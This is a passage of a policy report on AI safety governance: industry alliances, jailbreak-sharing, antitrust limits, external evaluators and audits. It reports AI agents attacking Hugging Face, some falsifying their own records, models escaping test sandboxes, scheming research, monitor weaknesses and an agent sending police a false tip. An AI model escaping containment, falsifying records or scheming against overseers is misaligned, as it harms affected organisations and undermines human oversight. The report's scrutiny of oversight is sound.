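Government testers mostly see what developers choose to show them, and each developer knows little about what its rivals have found. Cross-sector alliances, in which companies, governments, universities or civil society groups share expertise, access or money, can fill some of these gaps. Industry bodies let competitors warn one another about dangers. Universities do research that companies have no commercial reason to fund, and civil society groups look for harm to the public and support insiders who want to report it. But much of the money and access comes from developers, which could affect what gets studied.

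### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale to become a member, and must publish how it assesses and reduces their risks. It must also have a review process that can delay a release, and help pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

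These conditions help explain why Forum members did much better than other companies on the White House commitments of 2023, because the Forum admits companies that already publish the kind of document the researchers were looking for. The Forum also leaves out the companies that most need help. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the three that failed the latest AI Safety Index, were not among its six members in mid-2025.

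The Forum's main practical job is to pass on warnings. Someone who gets past one company's safeguards will probably try the same method on other models, but the first company has no general duty to tell its rivals. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and dangerous abilities that a company finds in its own models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. For example, if Microsoft's engineers discover a prompt that disables a safeguard, they can add it to a shared collection, and Google's engineers can test it on their own model before an attacker does.

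The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this has made their models safer. That is plausible, but the update doesn't say how many warnings members exchanged or give an example of a flaw fixed as a result. Sharing is also voluntary, and companies may be especially reluctant to share information that would embarrass them.

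The agreement couldn't have done much about July's attack on Hugging Face. For several days OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were probably responsible, so it couldn't warn anyone. Hugging Face wasn't a member either. The Forum plans to try sharing information with outsiders, starting with other frontier developers, but frontier models can also harm companies that don't build them.

The Frontier Model Forum's most useful product so far may be a scale for rating jailbreaks, which closely resembles the one that Anthropic and its partners began drafting after the export order in June. Version 1.0, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, combines scores on four criteria into one rating, and the criteria are much the same as those in the earlier draft. A government and a developer would now have a common way to rate a jailbreak, but they would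 still have no agreed point at which to withdraw a model.

The scale covers only cyber threats, and nobody yet knows how reliable it is. The Forum intends to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. If Amazon's and Anthropic's staff had rated June's bypass at opposite ends of the scale, the scale wouldn't have settled their disagreement.

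### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research. The Forum's founding members and several philanthropic donors set up the fund in late 2023 with a little over $10 million. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the fund's backers, together spent $3.64 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026. At that rate, they would spend as much on lobbying in nine months as the fund has had in three years.

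In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who received over $5 million in total. Four were universities (Caltech, Illinois, Morgan State and Toronto). The others included Apollo Research, which is building a monitor to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and SecureBio, which tests whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm.

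An earlier SecureBio project is the best evidence that company money can pay for research the company might not enjoy reading. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes its support, through the fund, for SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in a virus laboratory. When the researchers published their results in April 2025, expert virologists with internet access had averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. OpenAI had helped pay for a fund that produced one of the more worrying results about its own product. (Answering questions well doesn't prove that a model could guide a beginner through real laboratory work.)

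The fund has since lost some of its independence. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, originally administered it and awarded the grants. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over, so an organisation of developers now manages the money for research on its members' models. The fund invited proposals for the 11 new grants in late 2024, when Meridian still managed it, so we can't judge from their subjects whether the change has made a difference, though the next round will be better evidence.

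### What may rivals agree on?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The classic example is a cartel that raises prices by producing less. Sharing a warning about a jailbreak doesn't limit what companies sell, but agreeing not to release a more capable model before March does, even if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe.

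The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a restriction on output or innovation, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares safety cooperation to sharing technical information about cyberattacks, which the antitrust agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to cause concern. Sharing warnings about flaws, misuse and incidents is similar, but discussing release dates, spending on training or the pace of development comes much closer to the agreements that the law forbids.

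Antitrust officials doubt that companies need an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". But officials can only promise not to bring a case themselves. Customers can still sue, and can collect three times their losses if they win.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down enough for safety work to catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Eight days later, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The consumers allege that a coordinated slowdown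 could harm paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, 2026).

Three executives praising the same idea is weak evidence of an agreement, and the plaintiffs may well lose, but the case could still make company lawyers more cautious. An article in Just Security argues that uncertainty about the law already deters useful cooperation on security, which has to happen quickly when researchers discover a risk that also affects other companies. However, the Forum's members have shared warnings since 2025 without an exemption, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The case for an exemption is therefore much stronger for joint delays than for sharing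 information.

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would cover some of both. According to PRIA's summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, their bill would let companies share information and coordinate limited delays to deal with defined security risks. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing, and a court could stop conduct that harmed competition or made the risks worse. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said in a statement from Senator Schiff's office (2026) that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". According to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), senators got a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but Congress was still negotiating that bill at the end of November.

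In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, has called it a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. The same article describes how European carmakers worked together on technology to clean exhaust fumes, then agreed not to do better than the law required, for which the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI developers that agree on a common safety test could likewise agree not to run a harder one. An exemption should therefore protect agreements to meet a minimum safety standard, but not agreements not to exceed it.

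### University research

Professors with secure jobs can spend years on a question and publish results that a developer would prefer to keep quiet, but they mostly lack computing power and access to the best models.

In February 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, launched a consortium of more than 200 universities, companies and civil society groups to help it develop guidelines and tests. A year later, *Wired* reported that the government had sent members a new agreement that dropped references to AI safety and fairness and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". Government sponsorship, like company sponsorship, can influence research. It is unclear how much the consortium still does. CAISI made its 2026 testing agreements with individual developers, and the TRAINS specialists who advise on its evaluations come from federal agencies.

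Britain has concentrated on grants. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to pay for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It offers £50,000 to £1 million per project, and some researchers also get free computing from Amazon. By February 2026 the project's funding had grown from £15 million to £27 million (about $36 million), and the first 60 projects, in eight countries, had been awarded grants.

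OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also partners. But a public body runs the selection, and OpenAI has said its money doesn't influence the process. This arrangement is better than the AI Safety Fund's current one, because researchers don't have to impress an industry body to get a grant. UK AISI still relies on the same companies for access to their models, so it has some reason to avoid annoying them.

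Governments also give researchers access to computing power. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource has run as a pilot since January 2024, using computing power and other resources from federal agencies and companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. In Britain, the £225 million Isambard-AI supercomputer opened fully in Bristol in 2025 with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, shared by researchers in many fields. By comparison, xAI's first Colossus data centre started with about 100,000 chips in 2024. A university team can use such public resources to test a finished model or study a small one, but it can't reproduce the training of a frontier model, so it needs a developer's help to see when a dangerous ability appears during training.

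### Permission to test a model

To test whether a chatbot will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it for that help. Most developers' terms of service forbid this, so the company can suspend the researcher's account. It might also threaten to sue under laws against computer hacking or bypassing copyright protections. A graduate student who needs the account for a thesis may decide to choose another topic.

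*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections for people who test AI models. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for this testing. Developers can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal who claims to be one, so the paper suggests letting universities or another independent body approve researchers in advance. Developers would also have to offer a fair appeal to anyone they suspended by mistake. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

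Companies have adopted only parts of it. Several developers already protected people who report ordinary security flaws, such as a way to steal customers' data, but those protections don't necessarily cover someone who shows that a model gives racist advice. Anthropic and OpenAI have also paid up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks in programmes open to selected applicants. These programmes find real flaws, but the company chooses the subject and the participants, and OpenAI has made participants in its biology programme sign confidentiality agreements. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such programmes for many companies, published standard wording for a legal safe harbour that covers AI research, but it helps only where a company adopts it.

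In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from copyright law that would have removed part of the legal risk of this kind of testing, largely because the researchers' difficulties came from terms of service and suspended accounts. The technical safe harbour is therefore the more important half of the proposal, but companies have been slower to accept it than the legal half.

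### Civil society

Governments need to find out about AI accidents to learn from them, but most of the countries that the World Internet Conference assessed lack stable arrangements for doing so. The AI Incident Database, which a non-profit runs with volunteers, has collected more than 1,000 cases since 2020. Anyone can submit a case, and editors group the reports about each event.

The database relies heavily on press coverage, so it records public events much better than events inside laboratories. For example, there were no articles about the break-ins by Anthropic's models for it to include until the company disclosed them. A rise in its annual count can also mean that journalists are paying more attention.

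Only insiders can report most of what happens before an AI system is released. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then released former staff from those agreements. Groups such as the AI Whistleblower Initiative now help worried employees ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential details. In 2025 the Initiative led a campaign for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. At the time, OpenAI was the only leading company that had published its policy in full.

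An insider who speaks publicly can have considerable influence. The Associated Press reported that Trump made several changes to AI policy after a little-known Anthropic engineer resigned and warned about the dangers of AI, though the summer's break-ins had already put him under pressure. Staff who speak out need legal protection from retaliation. California's SB 53 provides some protection, but New York's legislators removed it from their own bill.

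Consumer groups can get access more simply, by buying the product. In November 2025 the American group PIRG published tests of AI toys, including a teddy bear called Kumma that used an OpenAI model. The bear told testers where to find knives and discussed sexual subjects. OpenAI suspended the toy's maker, FoloToy, which withdrew the bear and then put it back on sale within weeks. PIRG, a small non-profit, had found a failure that neither company had prevented and got a response within days, but it had no power over what the companies did next. Buying products also doesn't give consumer groups access to unreleased models.

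Civil society groups can prevent more harm if they help write the rules, as some did for the EU's Code of Practice. They are usually outnumbered on technical standards bodies. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory examined the European committee that drafts standards for the AI Act and found that 55% of its 143 members came from companies and consultancies and 9% from civil society. Attending meetings for years costs money, which a company can treat as a business expense. The committee's work mainly concerns high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, where the people affected have the greatest need for someone to speak for them.

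### Does company money decide what gets studied?

A sponsor can affect research through its choice of topics, without asking anyone to change a result. Suppose 50 teams want to study biological weapons and another 50 want to study discrimination, but a fund invites proposals only on weapons. Even if every study it pays for is honest and useful, lawmakers will end up with a lot of evidence about weapons and little about discrimination.

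The AI Safety Fund's latest calls covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. None of the 11 winning titles mentions discrimination, privacy or jobs. The fund exists to study frontier safety, so research on those subjects needs other funding. Strauss and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from leading AI companies and universities in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They found that company research increasingly concentrated on work done before release, such as alignment and testing, while attention to problems in use, such as bias, had declined. They also found gaps in research on medicine, finance and addictive features.

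More than half of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about industry's influence on academics, and these patterns fit that worry. They don't prove it is justified, since researchers may also study biological weapons rather than addictive chatbots because they think the danger is worse. The virology test is evidence against the strongest version of the worry, which implies that company-backed researchers avoid embarrassing their sponsors.

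Companies probably gain more influence by controlling access than by giving money. A philanthropist or a government can replace a company's grant, but only the developer can supply its unreleased model, its training records or a version of the model without safeguards. So an alliance fills a gap most convincingly when someone other than the company chooses the projects, as with the Alignment Project, and when researchers can start work without asking the company, as PIRG did.

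### Who is missing from a national security debate?

If the main danger is a cyberattack or a pathogen, the obvious experts work for developers, intelligence agencies and the military. The Super Intelligence Force partly reflects this. Intelligence and defence officials help lead it, but its members also include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers.

Trump said the Force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as to AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This outreach may let these groups share their views, but it doesn't give them a vote or access to the evidence. Their role in Congress may be similarly limited. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI safety caucus, which plans to investigate incidents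 using its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community.

The Associated Press mentions a recent case in which an AI agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. A false tip could lead to the arrest of an innocent person, even though such an agent might do badly on a secret test of hacking ability and the incident fell far short of the 50 deaths or injuries that American state laws treat as a catastrophe. A defence lawyer or civil rights group would want to know how the police check such tips and whether anyone tells the suspect that a machine sent them, which a weapons expert has no particular reason to ask.

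A group with different members may also rank the dangers differently. The World Internet Conference drew on technology companies, universities, non-profits and standards bodies, many of them Chinese. It left out military uses and concluded that the most pressing current harms come from crime and other misuse, unreliable information and failures in critical systems. It also wanted more work on catastrophic risks, because little is known about what would trigger them.

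Some secrecy is justified, since publishing a test on pathogens could help someone make a pathogen. But a consumer group doesn't need to see the test questions to help decide which incidents companies must report or what the public should learn after a test. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that officials should explain such decisions publicly and aren't doing so. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what government testing is for if the largest companies are also setting up their own evaluation systems and hiring outside evaluators.

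## Can external evaluators be independent of the companies they check?

So far, external evaluators are only partly independent of the companies they check. Some refuse developers' money, and METR has published at least one conclusion that must have been unwelcome to the developer hosting it. But the developer still decides which evaluator to let in and what that evaluator may see. It can also limit access later or skip the evaluation altogether, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

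### Testing a model and auditing a company

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral outside organisation should develop tests for AI models, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. She founded a non-profit that became METR. It measures how much models can do without human help, and studies whether developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research, another small evaluator, looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions.

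A test result often shows little beyond how a model behaves under the test's conditions. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, said it was "very difficult" to learn much about a model's behaviour outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are getting less accurate as AI systems get more complex.

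An audit examines how a company works. Suppose a developer claims that two senior employees approve every change to a model's safety filter. Questioning the model can't show whether they do, so an auditor would ask for the approval records, pick some changes at random and talk to the people who supposedly approved them.

METR now does some work of this second kind. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published in May 2026, METR examined Anthropic's argument that the risks from AI doing AI research were under control. The reviewers didn't need to find anything wrong with the model to object to the argument. They did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions.

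The July attack on Hugging Face is a good argument for auditing. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A pre-launch test of the next product would have missed that model. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole organisation, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions.

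The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents AI developers, describes the purpose more cautiously, saying that outside assessments may, where appropriate, help to "confirm or build confidence in safety claims". These assessments are useful only if they can also show that a claim is false.

### How much does an evaluator need to see?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them send queries and read the answers but not see how the model produced them. The paper says they also need white-box access to the model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access to things like training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

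Each kind of access leaves something out of reach:

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Ask questions and try to get round the safeguards, as any customer could | Which abilities the safeguards are hiding |
| Versions without safeguards | Measure what the model could do for a thief or a skilled jailbreaker | Why the model behaves as it does, and whether it behaves differently when nobody is testing it |
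| Model internals | Study the calculations behind an answer, or retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities | What the company knew and what it decided |
| Documents, logs and staff | Check how the company trained and used the model, and whether it followed its own rules | Whatever the company withheld or never recorded |

Queries alone are weak evidence of safety because they can miss rare failures. The developer in the earlier example reported that its model gave no useful help with pathogens in 500 trials. If the trials were independent, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 0.6%, or three divided by the number of trials. At 0.6%, a million such requests would produce 6,000 dangerous answers. To lower the limit to one in a million, the evaluator would need three million trials without a failure. An evaluator with access to the model's internals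 can instead use them to search for inputs that cause a failure.

Even this calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. If real attackers are more inventive than the testers, the limit means very little.

Information and time also matter. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat them as separate from access to the model, because an evaluator could have a model without safeguards but no explanation of how it was trained and only a few days to study it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave at least one outside evaluator a version of GPT-5 without safeguards, but no evaluator had continuous access for more than three weeks. The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what that means in practice.

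Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how far to trust an audit. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. Level 2 requires more non-public information and a broader look at the company. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 soon for the leading ones. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

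No auditor can currently guarantee that a determined company hasn't fooled it. Even a good audit can go out of date within weeks, because developers keep changing their models. The paper recommends that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

Some of the paper's contributors work for the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier auditing and endorsed Illinois's audit law, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The case for deeper access therefore comes partly from people who would get that access, though this doesn't make it wrong.

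### What happens when the company picks and pays

The best evidence on evaluator independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where some industrial plants have to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. Roughly half, selected at random, continued to choose their own auditors and pay them directly.

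Each plant in the other half got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke). The repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. The plants then cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

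This is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives and that honest audits can change what companies do. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund or the repeat visits, because the plants got all three together.

The factory audit scheme also carries over to AI imperfectly. A second engineer can check an emissions reading by putting a probe in the same chimney, but two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a model is likely to scheme, and no instrument could settle it. A regulator can also require audits of hundreds of factories, whereas there are only a handful of frontier AI developers and they can mostly decline. Assigning evaluators at random would be difficult with so few qualified, but paying them from a central fund and having a second team repeat part of the work seem fairly easy to copy.

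METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and model evaluations, though companies provide access and free use of their models. It can afford to refuse payment because it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its list of updates, but most evaluators can't count on similar funding.

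Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator, working inside the company, was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators had argued in an open letter on minimum conditions that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Faculty may do excellent work, but a harsh report could cost Accenture much more than the evaluation fee, which gives it more to lose than the Gujarat auditors had.

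An evaluator that refuses a company's money still depends on the company for access, and so do government testers. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR has avoided this dependence by testing downloadable models from DeepSeek and Qwen without involving their developers, but such tests don't show what happens inside a company.

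Staff who move between developers and evaluators create another tie. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for moves in both directions and public disclosure of financial relationships. However, long waiting periods could make it harder for evaluators to recruit experts, as they could for a government agency.

### Who controls the report?

Developers' contracts with some evaluators can bar the evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to one contract that Reuters saw. Companies have a fair reason for this, since a report could reveal how to misuse a model or help a rival copy it. But the information a company most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, may also be what an outsider needs to judge how dangerous the model is.

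An evaluator that has seen the unredacted evidence can at least tell readers whether the redactions matter. Anthropic published a redacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work but gave METR the full version, and METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote each company a private report. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public version. A company could therefore keep readers from seeing the evidence behind a conclusion.

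### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack strained these arrangements further. On 28 July METR listed what outsiders would need to investigate an AI incident thoroughly. According to The Decoder, the list included the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. The next day METR reached an agreement with OpenAI that covered only some of these items.

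Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices for a planned two days. OpenAI chose the period they would examine, from 26 June to 13 July. They agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why, including one OpenAI had added about whether the design of the hacking test contributed to the behaviour. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

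The investigators couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search the company's systems themselves. They could ask for data and question researchers, and spoke to nine in some depth. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. On the third visit it supplied many more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300.

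They then checked whether the new set was complete by taking 100 random messages that agents had posted to one another and looking for the transcript in which each was written. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This was better than taking OpenAI's word for it, but OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check was much better at catching careless omissions than deliberate ones.

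The three investigators had six days to read 1,300 transcripts, or about 72 each per day, and many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is roughly a short word). They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and spot-checked what they could. METR reports that the analysis agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and it couldn't rule out that the analysis agents had lied.

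METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing on OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning, though the investigators' confidential report to OpenAI had more than 100. METR could say whether it thought any important redaction had gone unexplained, and it wrote that none had.

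In a footnote, the investigators wrote that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. They deserve credit for the disclosure, which shows fairly clearly how dependence on access can influence even an unpaid evaluator.

Still, the public learned a lot it wouldn't otherwise have known, including that roughly 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had learned to falsify parts of their own records. OpenAI also gave the investigators more data when they asked. The arrangement worked reasonably well with a willing company, but it offers little help when a company doesn't want to cooperate.

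### Evaluators can cause accidents too

Independence doesn't make an evaluator competent or careful. A cybersecurity test should run in a sealed environment where the model can attack only dummy targets, because a model that can get out could harm real systems. In 2026, misconfigured tests run with Irregular, a security contractor that tests frontier models, let Meta's and Google's models reach real companies.

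Greater access would make such mistakes more dangerous. Evaluators often need models with the safeguards turned off. METR did at OpenAI, because the ordinary cyber filters had interfered with its analysis. Evaluators may also hold information that criminals want to steal. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models, and later searched METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

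At present, the developer is usually the only party able to supervise the evaluator, which is odd when the evaluator is meant to check the developer. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations for several weeks after its own models escaped from tests. The pause may well have been prudent, but a company with something to hide could halt evaluations and give the same reason. Someone other than the developer that hired the evaluator needs to decide whether the test environment is safe and investigate when it fails. The California and New York laws don't provide for this, since they make developers responsible for reporting incidents.

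### Moving evaluators into the building

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch a model being trained and hear what worried the staff, instead of getting a finished model for two weeks.

Both companies also endorsed editorial freedom for evaluators. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October the companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Other proposals under discussion would have had company employees observe evaluators at work, or barred evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that it reserved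 a right of approval only for firms it hadn't worked with before.

Anthropic gave METR much better terms than that. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The team can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

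Customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information remain off limits. The last exclusion could matter a great deal after an accident, because if a company's lawyers direct the investigation, much of what they learn may be privileged.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside the largest banks, but said the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the regulator and the bank can't remove them, whereas METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

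OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they get access to some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data. The details, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes and summarises them, are more modest than Altman's pledge:

| Evaluator and host | Task | Main restriction |
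|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic has to approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, over four months | Limits on publishing what employees say |
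| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' inner workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi welcomes the four choices but argues that this isn't employee-level access. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. He also objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That is slightly too harsh, because Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests, and METR has already done useful work on its monitoring. In a three-week exercise published in October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee found several new weaknesses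 in the system that watches OpenAI's internal agents. But testing whether a monitor works is different from finding out what managers do when it raises an alarm, and nobody appears to have that job.

OpenAI's staff may also be reluctant to talk. In early October the company fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would be a problem for evaluators who depend on interviews, even if the firings were justified.

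Apollo's terms add to that problem. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

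## What happened when other industries policed themselves?

Companies in chemicals, nuclear power, finance and aviation have all partly policed themselves, with very different results. American chemical companies that joined a programme without penalties cut their pollution no faster than companies outside it. Nuclear operators inspect one another under a strict public regulator, and their plants have become much more reliable. Stockbrokers have a private regulator with real powers, but it missed one of the largest frauds in history. Boeing employees did much of the government's safety checking on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed within five months of each other.

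### Chemicals: promises without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The reputations of other chemical companies suffered too, because most people didn't distinguish one company from another. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash, who has studied industry self-regulation, explains that trade associations tend to regulate their members when the public considers their industry unsafe or untrustworthy.

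The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 practices on subjects such as pollution and process safety, but didn't specify the results a company had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for ignoring the codes, but had never done so.

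A programme like this can go wrong if dirty companies join to improve their image, which economists call adverse selection. It can also go wrong if membership protects companies from criticism and they relax as a result, which is a form of moral hazard.

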